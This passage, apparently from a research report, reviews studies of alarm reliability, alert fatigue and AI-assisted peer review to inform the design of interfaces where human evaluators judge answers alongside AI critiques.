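| Always right | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
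| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

The students with frequent false alarms did worse than those with no alert. They still accepted 93% of the true alarms, along with 35% of the false ones. But they took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first, while the two groups whose alarms were always right took about 0.4 seconds.

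False alarms also reduced reliance on the alert. The alert that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge while it was silent. But their joystick control was worse than the perfect-alert group's even before any alarm sounded, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Misses had a more limited effect. Students whose alert often missed failures watched the gauge more, but responded to alarms as quickly as those with the perfect alert.

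If critiques work the same way, false ones will slow evaluators down even when a critique is valid. However, each group had only about eight students. The alert prone to false alarms also sounded 72 times, compared with eight for the one prone to misses, so the interruptions may have caused some of the harm, as Dixon and colleagues acknowledge.

Other experiments differ on which error is worse. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked where people looked during simulated drone flights. They found that an alert prone to misses drew people's eyes away from their other task, while one prone to false alarms made them slower to look at what it warned about. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) reports that an alert with four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy and performance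 on a second task, and that alerts prone to misses seemed to hurt performance.

### How reliable an aid has to be

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed 16 studies to find how reliable an automated aid must be for people to do better with it than without it. Their answer, about 70%, has become a common rule of thumb. They scored each of 35 comparisons between people with and without an aid as +1 if the aid significantly helped, −1 if it significantly harmed and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of 2 or −2 where a study tested several levels of reliability. They then fitted a line relating these scores to reliability, the share of all cases in which the aid was right. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

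Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis with a better method in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They used the size of each effect instead of scores based on statistical significance, which depend heavily on the number of participants. They also dropped studies without a proper comparison group and added newer ones, for a total of 34 comparisons from 12 studies. The line now crossed zero at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

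Even this estimate depends on very little evidence of harm. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse, and without them there would have been no crossing point to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used similar flight tasks. One was the published version of the experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

A reliability threshold is also a poor guide to how often an evaluator will meet a false alarm. The critic in the first example is right about 80% of answers however many are flawed, so it always passes the 70% test, even when 96% of its flags are wrong. A critic that never objected would be 95% reliable if 5% of answers were flawed. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with software that warns air traffic controllers of possible collisions. The software passed their threshold if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly left unflagged,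 and failed if they counted none of them.

Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between the share of an aid's warnings that were right and how much the aid helped, although that share would seem a better measure. The studies may have been too few and too varied to show a link.

### Following, checking or ignoring

People can respond to a doubtful warning by following it, ignoring it or checking it. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined results from 22 studies in which people did a second task while using a warning system. When the share of correct warnings rose by 10 percentage points, people followed about 7 points more of them without checking, and checked about 5 points fewer. When fewer than about 70% of warnings were right, people checked them more often than they followed them blindly. When the system gave no warning, people checked more often than they trusted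 the silence if it was right less than about 60% of the time. Only three studies measured how often people checked warnings, so these figures are rough.

This suggests that people adjust their effort fairly sensibly when they can check a warning. But Schuler describes experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, where most people who could not check the alarms either followed or ignored at least 90% of them. They ignored nearly all alarms only when half or fewer were right. When people could check, these extreme strategies mostly disappeared, except with the least reliable alarms.

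Another common response is probability matching, in which people who know that 70% of alarms are right follow about 70% of them. If they can't tell which alarms are right, they will be correct only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if they followed every alarm. An evaluator who accepted roughly the share of critiques they expected to be right, without checking them, would make the same mistake.

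Schuler also reports evidence that misses can damage trust faster than false alarms. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey, reducing the share of correct alarms from 90% to 70% lowered blind compliance by roughly 25%. Reducing the share of correct silences by only five points, from 98% to 93%, lowered blind reliance by about the same amount.

Studies of drivers are similarly mixed. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* (2023), drivers who had received a false alarm were slower to move over for the next emergency vehicle, but two false alarms were no worse than one. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), drivers ignored warnings whether or not the system was reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers followed warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. False alarms often reduce people's response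 to warnings, but there is no standard rate at which this happens.

### Too many warnings or the same ones too often

Doctors' responses to computer warnings provide evidence from years of real work. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people receive too much information to pick out what matters, especially if much of it is useless. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to a particular warning as it becomes familiar. Overload would be a reason to remove useless warnings, and desensitisation a reason to retire old ones or change how they look.

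The researchers analysed records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. Their computer system showed them about 1.27 million reminders, for example that a patient was due for a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug allergies and interactions. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

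Clinicians accepted fewer reminders if they received more of them. For each additional reminder per visit, the acceptance rate was 30% lower (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). This is a relative fall, so a rate of 20% would become 14%. A rate that falls this quickly can cancel out the benefit of showing more. Suppose a clinician who sees one reminder per visit accepts 40% of them:

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Number accepted per visit |
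|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.48 |

On these figures, a fourth reminder would reduce the total number accepted. But this assumes that additional reminders cause the lower acceptance rate, and Ancker and colleagues only compared clinicians who happened to receive different numbers of reminders. Those who received more may have had patients with more complicated problems, although the researchers adjusted for how many conditions the patients had.

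Repetition mattered too. About 26% of reminders and 32% of drug warnings repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. For every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats, the acceptance rate was 10% lower. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, and 52% when they had accepted it. Ancker and colleagues could not review more than a million warnings by hand, so they treated repeats as a sign of useless warnings.

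Several other tests found no effect. Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits per year did not accept fewer warnings, but these yearly totals cannot show whether people became less attentive at the end of a long day. For drug warnings, the links with repetition and patients' complexity were in the same direction as for reminders, but were not significant after adjustment. Acceptance of drug warnings was already below 1%, so it could not fall much further. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which seemed to contradict the overload explanation. The researchers suspect that an unmeasured factor, such as patients taking many medicines, explains this result.

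They also found little sign of desensitisation. They followed six new reminders from their introduction, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. Even that fall may have happened because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

This suggests that repeating the same objection to one answer may affect evaluators differently from raising a familiar type of objection to a new answer. The first is like sending a clinician repeated reminders about one patient. The second is more like sending a familiar reminder about a new patient, which did not clearly reduce acceptance. Removing duplicate objections may therefore matter more than varying the wording of common ones.

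However, other studies found that responses declined over time. In one cited by Ancker and colleagues, doctors' response rate to notices about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2.7 million prescription warnings shown to 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul over 18 months. The warnings appeared as a line of text below the order and did not interrupt the doctor. Doctors overrode 61.9% of them. The override rate began to rise after a year and was on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12. It rose more among doctors who received more warnings.

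Cha and colleagues suggest that fatigue from a year of use may have increased overrides. But the system was also issuing warnings more often by then, so the rise could equally be due to overload. The study of six new reminders, some of which may have run for little more than six months, might also have been too limited to detect a decline that takes a year to appear.

### Why an override may be the right decision

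Clinicians often override drug-allergy warnings, meaning they go ahead despite them. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of two large academic medical centres where the override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) reports that doctors still override more than 90% of drug-interaction warnings.

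These figures alone do not show that doctors have stopped paying attention. If only 12.4% of allergy warnings were worth acting on, a perfect doctor would override the other 87.6%. A doctor who accepted warnings at random could have the same override rate but miss most of the important ones.

Many overrides seem justified. Doctors often explain that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble, that monitoring will be enough, or that the benefit outweighs the risk. The records behind the warnings can also be wrong. In one study that Légat and colleagues describe, 20 of 55 patients who returned to a medical centre after a negative test for penicillin allergy had the allergy re-entered in their records without good reason. Légat and colleagues found only one study that measured what happened to patients after doctors overrode allergy warnings, and harm was infrequent in that study.

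It is more useful to know whether people override warnings they should accept. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of drug-interaction warnings in which experts reviewed patients' charts to identify inappropriate overrides. The only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of less important warnings shown at the same time. This comes closer to showing that nitpicks distract evaluators from serious flaws, but the study was small and did not vary the number of warnings experimentally.

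Similarly, an evaluator who rejects 80% of critiques could be careless, or could be judging correctly that most are spurious. If answers have improved and the critic's flags are now right only 17% of the time, a careful evaluator's rejection rate should rise.

### Reviewers who get used to AI-written code

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, looked for signs that people become less careful as they review more work by AI. They examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code changes that AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin had submitted to public projects between January and July 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten such changes. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the later half.

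This is a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the later half, 52% of reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often, and 20% did not change. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last tenth.

The written comments did not become noticeably less careful. They averaged about 17 or 18 words throughout, and the researchers found no steady decline in the range of vocabulary, technical detail or constructive suggestions. Individual reviewers' comments did change over time, but not in any common direction. A model trained on these changes was only slightly better at recognising later comments than labelling every comment late (F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.71). This suggests that fading attention may be hard to detect from the wording of evaluators' comments.

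Approval of code written by people showed no clear trend over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The rise also remained after the researchers adjusted for the date and the size of each change. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's code may have improved. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, which would improve the code they received even if the agent stayed the same.

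Better code could explain the entire rise. Suppose reviewers always approve 60% of sound changes and 10% of flawed ones. If the share of sound changes increased from 41% to about 53%, approval would rise from 30.5% to 36.6% without any loss of attention. The researchers could not rule this out because their data did not include how many defects the approved code contained.

The reviewers were also judging AI-written code, not AI critiques of it. If they did become less careful, the closest parallel is an evaluator who gradually trusts the answers more and looks for fewer flaws. That evaluator might value critiques more because they save searching, or dismiss them because the answers usually seem fine. The study cannot show which is more likely.

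### Evaluators who have to answer every item

A doctor can click past a warning and a driver can ignore a beep, but a paid evaluator has to enter a judgment for every answer, and sometimes for every critique. The evaluator can still enter one without thinking about it. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, for example, the students who accepted all eight suggestions had responded to every item.

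The errors that fatigue causes could also depend on which response takes the least effort. Doctors in the Seoul hospital overrode a warning if they did nothing, so inattention led to missed warnings. When a form already contains the critic's objections, doing nothing accepts them, and inattention leads to false alarms. Tired evaluators may therefore accept too many critiques, despite the high override rates in medicine.

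Even when people must judge every case, they can make poor use of accurate advice. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people made a series of yes-or-no judgments with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and stated how certain it was each time. They used the aid poorly, combining its judgments with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. Evaluators may therefore reject some valid critiques even if the critic rarely raises false alarms.

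Evaluators also often lack the feedback that students received in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, where the screen turned green or red after each trial to show whether the response was right. The students could therefore quickly learn how often the alert was wrong. Schuler found in laboratory experiments that people used this kind of feedback to adjust how they responded to warnings. Evaluators who can recognise a spurious critique may become warier of the critic, as in the cry-wolf experiments, but those who can't have no reason to lose trust. The cry-wolf effect is therefore most likely on tasks where people can check objections for themselves, while over-reliance is the greater danger on the harder tasks for which developers most want AI critics.

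Repeated exposure can also help. Fact-checkers, for example, became more accurate with practice. But what evaluators learn about a critic can become outdated. An evaluator who got used to a critic when half its flags were right may keep accepting them too readily after the answers improve and only 17% are right. If most flags are wrong at first, evaluators may keep dismissing them after the critic moves to harder tasks, where more answers are flawed and more flags are right.

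## What conference peer review shows about AI objections

Peer review is one of the few settings in which experts read lists of AI objections and have real decisions to make. Conferences are a main place to publish AI research. Several reviewers list each paper's strengths and weaknesses and usually score it, and senior colleagues then decide whether to accept it. The weaknesses listed in an AI-written review are critiques in the sense used so far. Their readers usually know the subject well, unlike most of the students and crowdworkers in laboratory experiments.

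### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of a major AI conference. As Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe, the organisers produced one AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. It took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper:

1. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined the paper in five passes, which covered its main argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work.
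2. It combined the results into a draft with detailed lists of strengths and weaknesses.
3. It checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and revised it.
4. A second model looked for problems such as offensive language, and people inspected the reviews it flagged.

The AI reviews were clearly labeled and gave no scores or recommendations. They appeared beside at least two human reviews in the first of two phases, and senior committee members could use them to decide which papers advanced to the second. Authors and ordinary reviewers saw the AI reviews later, with the rejection or when authors could reply. Most reviewers had therefore probably written their own review before they read the AI's, like the radiologists who judged first.

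The organisers then asked people how far they agreed with statements about particular reviews, on a scale from −2 to 2. They received 5,834 responses. The table shows the differences between the average ratings of AI and human reviews:

| Quality of the review | AI compared with human |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
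| Suggesting improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Making technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
| Giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

These differences partly depend on who answered. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review 0 and committee members rated every review 1, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human ones 0.35, even though nobody preferred either kind. When Biswas and colleagues compared the ratings within each group, the differences were larger among authors than among committee members. The respondents were also volunteers, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

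Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Other complaints were that it dwelt on minor issues and wrote too much, which made more work for readers.

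The results of a test with planted errors fit these opinions. The researchers had a model insert 783 errors into published papers, one at a time, and ran the system on each altered version. It caught 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the significance errors. The dedicated pass for significance had caught 53%, so GPT-5 dropped some valid objections when it condensed its findings into one review. The test measured only recall. When two people checked 35 of the planted errors, they agreed that nine were too minor to mention, so some of the misses did no harm.

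Kim and colleagues offer a better check on whether AI objections are right. They had 45 scientists judge whether criticisms of papers in the Nature family were correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a combined measure of all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, mostly because they lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions, lost track of long documents or exaggerated small problems. But their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. The researchers limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged 8.8, so the AI might have scored lower with longer lists.

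### Useful reviews and changed minds

Overall, 53.9% of respondents at AAAI-26 found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. But only 13.8% of committee members agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed.

The radiologists behaved similarly, rarely revising a diagnosis after seeing the AI's. The reviewers may have held on to their first impressions, most of the AI's objections may have been too minor to change a verdict, or the reviewers may have been influenced without noticing. The trial cannot separate these explanations because every paper received an AI review, which left no comparison group. Biswas and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers changed their scores, or whether senior members would have made different decisions without the AI reviews.

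### Randomised rules on AI use at ICML 2026

An experiment at ICML 2026, another major conference, did have a comparison group. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies for reviewers. The conservative policy banned language models from every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to assess the paper, find its weaknesses or suggest points for the review.

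The researchers took reviewers who were willing to follow either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed AI use. They randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one. In 940 cases, a paper had at least one reviewer from each group, so the researchers could compare reviews of the same paper:

| Outcome | Permissive minus conservative | 95% confidence interval |
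|---|---|---|
| Score (1 to 6) | 0.002 | −0.067 to 0.071 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 0.004 | −0.064 to 0.072 |
| Length in characters | 199 | 44 to 354 |

Senior colleagues, called area chairs, rated the quality of the reviews about equally in the 560 papers where they had rated both kinds.

A second comparison gave similar results. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed AI use, the researchers randomly moved a tenth to the conservative policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of that tenth and 26.5% of the rest. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length halved the rating difference, so area chairs may partly have been rewarding longer reviews.

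Many reviewers broke the rules, which makes the results harder to interpret. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. The effect of the assigned policy on scores is roughly

effect of using AI × difference in use between the groups

In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using AI, 69 points more than under the conservative policy. The confidence interval rules out a difference in scores of more than about 0.07, so using AI could have changed the average score by at most 0.07 / 0.69, or about 0.1 points. However, a program that detects AI-written text classed 65% of a sample of reviews under the permissive policy and 52% under the conservative policy as at least partly AI-written. If that 13-point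 gap reflects the real difference in use, the limit is 0.07 / 0.13, or more than half a point on a six-point scale. The program doesn't detect other uses of AI, so the gap in use was probably larger than 13 points, but nobody knows by how much.

The experiment also tested only for a shift in general harshness, not for a change in sensitivity, so it could have missed changes in accuracy that left the average score the same.

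The experiment gives a reason to be careful with opinions about usefulness. Of the surveyed reviewers who had used AI, 76.2% said it improved their reviews and 57.2% said it made them more confident in their evaluations. But in the comparison within papers, there was almost no difference in either quality or confidence. Both results can be true, because the survey covers people who chose to use AI, while the experiment covers everyone assigned to each policy. Similarly, the favourable ratings at AAAI-26 do not show that decisions improved.

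The main limitation of the ICML evidence on seeing several critiques at once is that nobody gave the reviewers any. Those who used AI decided when to consult it and what to ask. Some did ask for objections. Under the permissive policy, 14.8% of reviewers had used AI to identify strengths or weaknesses, which the policy forbade, and 40.7% had used it to check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention. But a reviewer who asks AI about a suspicious equation already had a doubt, unlike one who receives a list of eight complaints about a paper that had seemed sound.

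### Comments on reviewers' drafts at ICLR 2025

Reviewers at ICLR 2025 received lists of AI comments on their own reviews. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the conference's reviews for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, an AI system posted comments on remarks that seemed vague, mistaken or unprofessional. For instance, if the reviewer had asked for results already in the paper, the AI could point to them. Reviewers could revise their text or ignore the comments.

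The system favoured precision. Two models wrote comments, a third merged them, and a fourth removed inaccurate, superficial or nitpicking ones, because the researchers did not want to overwhelm or annoy reviewers. Comments saying that a reviewer had misunderstood the paper were rare, because the system made them only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. Reviewers who received feedback got between one and 17 comments, with an average of three or four.

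Of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, reviewers revised 26.6%, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The 26.6% leaves out selected reviews that received no comments, usually because the AI judged them good enough already. Even if reviewers revised none of those, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the comments caused many revisions. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised text in 89 of 100 cases, though these cases came from reviewers who had used most of their comments.

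The comments had little effect on verdicts. Before authors replied, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average change in scores did not differ significantly. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly either. This is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the system to improve reviewers' existing points rather than suggest new ones, and the AI did not see the scores. The trial shows that experts will act on AI comments about how they express a criticism, which is a smaller step than changing their opinion of a paper.

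In the study by Thakkar and colleagues, reviewers who revised their text used a larger share of the comments when they had received fewer. But longer lists do not seem to have discouraged reviewers from revising. The reported totals imply an average of 3.6 comments for reviewers who revised and 3.7 for those who did not. Neither result shows how a longer list would affect the same reviewer, because the researchers did not assign the number of comments at random. Vague reviews drew more comments, and the people who wrote them may have been less willing to revise.

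### When AI reviewers agree

When several AI critiques make the same point, evaluators need to know how much evidence that agreement provides. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, analysed 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, 21% of which a detection program had labelled as fully AI-generated. They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning that two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

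Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if they were AI-generated and 0.467 otherwise. The difference is small, and it depends on the program having labelled the reviews correctly. It was much larger when Baumann and colleagues had AI models review 60 of the papers themselves:

| Reviews compared | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Of different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

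These AI reviews all came from the same set of instructions, which probably made them more alike than AI reviews are in ordinary use. The similarity measure depends on wording as well as content, so two reviews could score as similar while making different criticisms.

Some of the similarity came from stock questions. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. A question that critics ask equally often about papers with and without a problem is no evidence of that problem, however many critics ask it. Agreement that a particular equation is wrong is more informative, because critics would be unlikely to pick the same equation by chance, though they may all have misread it in the same way.

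The scores follow a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.49 between different AI models but only 0.15 between AI and human reviewers. If all the shared variation between AI models were error, two such AI reviewers would be worth about 1.3 independent ones by the earlier formula. But some of that variation may reflect real qualities that human reviewers miss.

However, a further experiment suggests that at least some of it is error. Baumann and colleagues gave a model the text of each of the 60 papers with its AI review and told it to rewrite the paper for a higher score without running new experiments. The changes were mostly stylistic. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale, and all three AI reviewers in this test raised more scores than they lowered. Several AI critics that favor the same style could similarly all criticize a flawed answer too lightly if it is written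 in that style.

The AI reviewers also gave higher scores than human reviewers, averaging 7.3 out of 10 for GPT-5.1 and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for humans. Their instructions required them to list weaknesses for every paper, so they wrote objections even to papers they rated highly. An evaluator who sees the objections without the scores, as at AAAI-26, could easily think the AI's opinion of a paper is worse than it is.

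Human scores were also better at predicting which papers the conference accepted. Baumann and colleagues compared the two on 8,015 papers that had at least one human and one AI-generated review. If you pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the accepted paper has the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time, counting ties as half. (This measure is known as the AUC, and a coin toss would score 50%.)

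This does not prove that human reviewers judged the papers better. The decision-makers could see the reviews and may have given less weight to those that looked AI-generated. The human averages probably also combined more reviews per paper, which makes an average more reliable. People submitted the AI-generated reviews, so they may have chosen some of the "AI" scores themselves.

### What peer review leaves open

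None of these studies varied how many AI objections to a paper the reviewers saw, the order of the objections, or how many were spurious. AAAI-26 comes closest to studying an evaluator with a list of critiques, but it collected only opinions about the effect and did not measure it. The ICML 2026 experiment measured the effect of permitting reviewers to use AI, and the ICLR 2025 experiment measured the effect of giving reviewers comments on their own writing.

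A conference also has no reliable record of which papers deserved acceptance, so its decisions are a poor standard for measuring accuracy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another large AI conference, sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. As Kim and colleagues note in their study of Nature-family reviews, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A change in acceptance rates after AI reviews were introduced would show that the reviews had affected decisions, but not whether the decisions had improved.

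Planted flaws would provide a clearer standard. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted. Experts evidently miss a great deal on their own, so even a list with several spurious objections might help them. Testing this would require showing such a list to some reviewers and not others.

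An experiment that NeurIPS designed for its 2026 conference partly fills this gap. For each paper, it randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, to consult a model freely or to consult it with structured guidance. It records every exchange with the model, so researchers will be able to trace an objection from the AI's reply to the final review. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. But their ratings may again favour longer reviews, and reviewers will still get objections mainly by asking for them.

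## How to design and test a labelling interface

A labelling interface is the screen on which an evaluator reads an answer, sees any critiques and enters a judgment. The table lists nine design choices, in roughly the order an evaluator encounters them. Support is "direct" if it comes from experiments with AI critiques, "carried over" if it comes from other kinds of advice or warning, and "plausible" if it rests only on theory or argument.

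| Choice | Error it should reduce | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a judgment before any critique | Over-reliance on the critic | Time, and some valid critiques rejected | Carried over, mixed |
| Show few critiques | False alarms and skimming | More missed flaws | Mostly carried over; direct tests compare only none, four and eight |
| Merge duplicates | Counting repetition as extra evidence | A distinct objection may disappear | Carried over |
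| Randomise the order | Too much weight on the top critique | A serious flaw may sit at the bottom | Plausible |
| Quote the passage and source | Accepting critiques unchecked | More to read | Carried over |
| Hide the critic's confidence | Deferring to confident mistakes | Harder to know what to check first | Carried over, mixed |
| Leave the form blank | Accepting objections by default | More typing | Carried over |
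| Show critiques only on request | Spoiling judgments that were already right | People who miss a flaw may not ask | Carried over, weak |
| Require a verdict on each critique | Accepting or rejecting the whole list | Time | Carried over |

### Judging before the critiques appear

Asking for a judgment first is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick, automatic decisions and makes people think. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the idea on AI advice with 199 crowdworkers in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

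Each participant tried two versions of the task. In one version there was no AI. In two others the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared at once, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The remaining three versions used forcing functions:

- People chose an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
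- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The last column is calculated from the other two, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

| | All questions | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| Forcing functions | 57% | 27% | 67% |

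When the AI was wrong, forcing functions more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much worse than those with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also rejected more good suggestions. Forcing functions raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was right, so they improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than 5 / (19 + 5), or about 21%, of cases. They therefore suit a critic that raises many spurious objections better than a precise one.

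The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for a first judgment over a simple delay. People rated the forced versions as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mostly helps people with a high "need for cognition" (those who enjoy thinking hard), but the evidence for this is thin. On the whole task, including the replacement, such people improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong, while the others improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts in picking the ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

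Newer tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the mock criminal cases described earlier, Agudo and colleagues found that people who judged first were not clearly more accurate in the end. After seeing the AI's mistaken assessment, 43.2% of them were right, compared with 34.2% of people who saw it from the start.

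*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) studied a task closer to labelling. It asked 34 employees of a large company to write answers to questions about benefits, leave and travel, with a reference document and an AI-drafted reply to help them. Half the drafts contained invented information. In half of their tasks, one group had to write their own answer before seeing the draft, but this did not significantly reduce the harm from bad drafts. Some participants combined the AI's wrong answer with the right one. One such reply allowed an employee to pay for a private hotel stay with the company's credit card, then explained how to book with a personal card.

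An evaluator could write a sound list of flaws and then add the critic's spurious ones to it. The interface should store the first judgment separately from the final one, so that there is at least a record of what the evaluator thought before seeing the critiques.

Forcing people to write first may also make them rely more on the AI in later tasks. When people in that group did not have to write first, they used the AI's draft in 61% of tasks, compared with 42% for people whose forcing function was highlighted text. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that people were saving effort after the harder tasks. They suggest using forcing functions only when the AI is unsure. A designer could instead ask evaluators to judge a random tenth of answers before seeing the critiques, which adds little work and shows how often critiques change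 people's minds.

### Number, duplicates and order

A designer can use the threshold formula given earlier to decide which critiques are worth showing, but must still choose what to do with the rest. Tiered warnings are a compromise between a short list and a long one. The system displays the most serious warnings prominently, or requires people to respond to them, and keeps minor ones in a list that people can open. Google used tiers like this for its code checks, with a stricter limit on false positives for warnings that stopped a program from compiling than for comments shown during review.

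The hospital evidence for tiers is indirect. Alruwaili and colleagues describe two relevant studies. In one, by Shah and colleagues in several US hospitals, doctors inappropriately overrode fewer warnings about kidney patients when the warnings took account of the patient's situation. The other, across 14 hospitals, linked override rates to where on the screen a warning appeared. These results suggest that relevance and prominence matter, but neither study compares tiered warnings with a single list.

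Sorting critiques into tiers by severity should reduce the number of nitpicks that evaluators read before they reach a serious flaw. But if the critic mislabels a fatal error as "minor", few evaluators will open that list and see it. Evaluators may also take an empty top tier as a sign that the answer is sound.

Merging duplicates keeps people from treating five versions of an objection as five pieces of evidence. For the same reason, the merged critique should not carry a label such as "raised by five critics". The software should merge two critiques only if they describe the same flaw. Quoting the same line is not enough, because one line of code can contain both a security hole and an arithmetic error.

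A designer who ranks critiques by score can still randomise the order for a small share of answers and compare how often evaluators accept the same critique in different positions. If they accept it 60% of the time at the top and 45% at the bottom, its position accounts for the difference of 15 percentage points.

### Making a critique cheap to check

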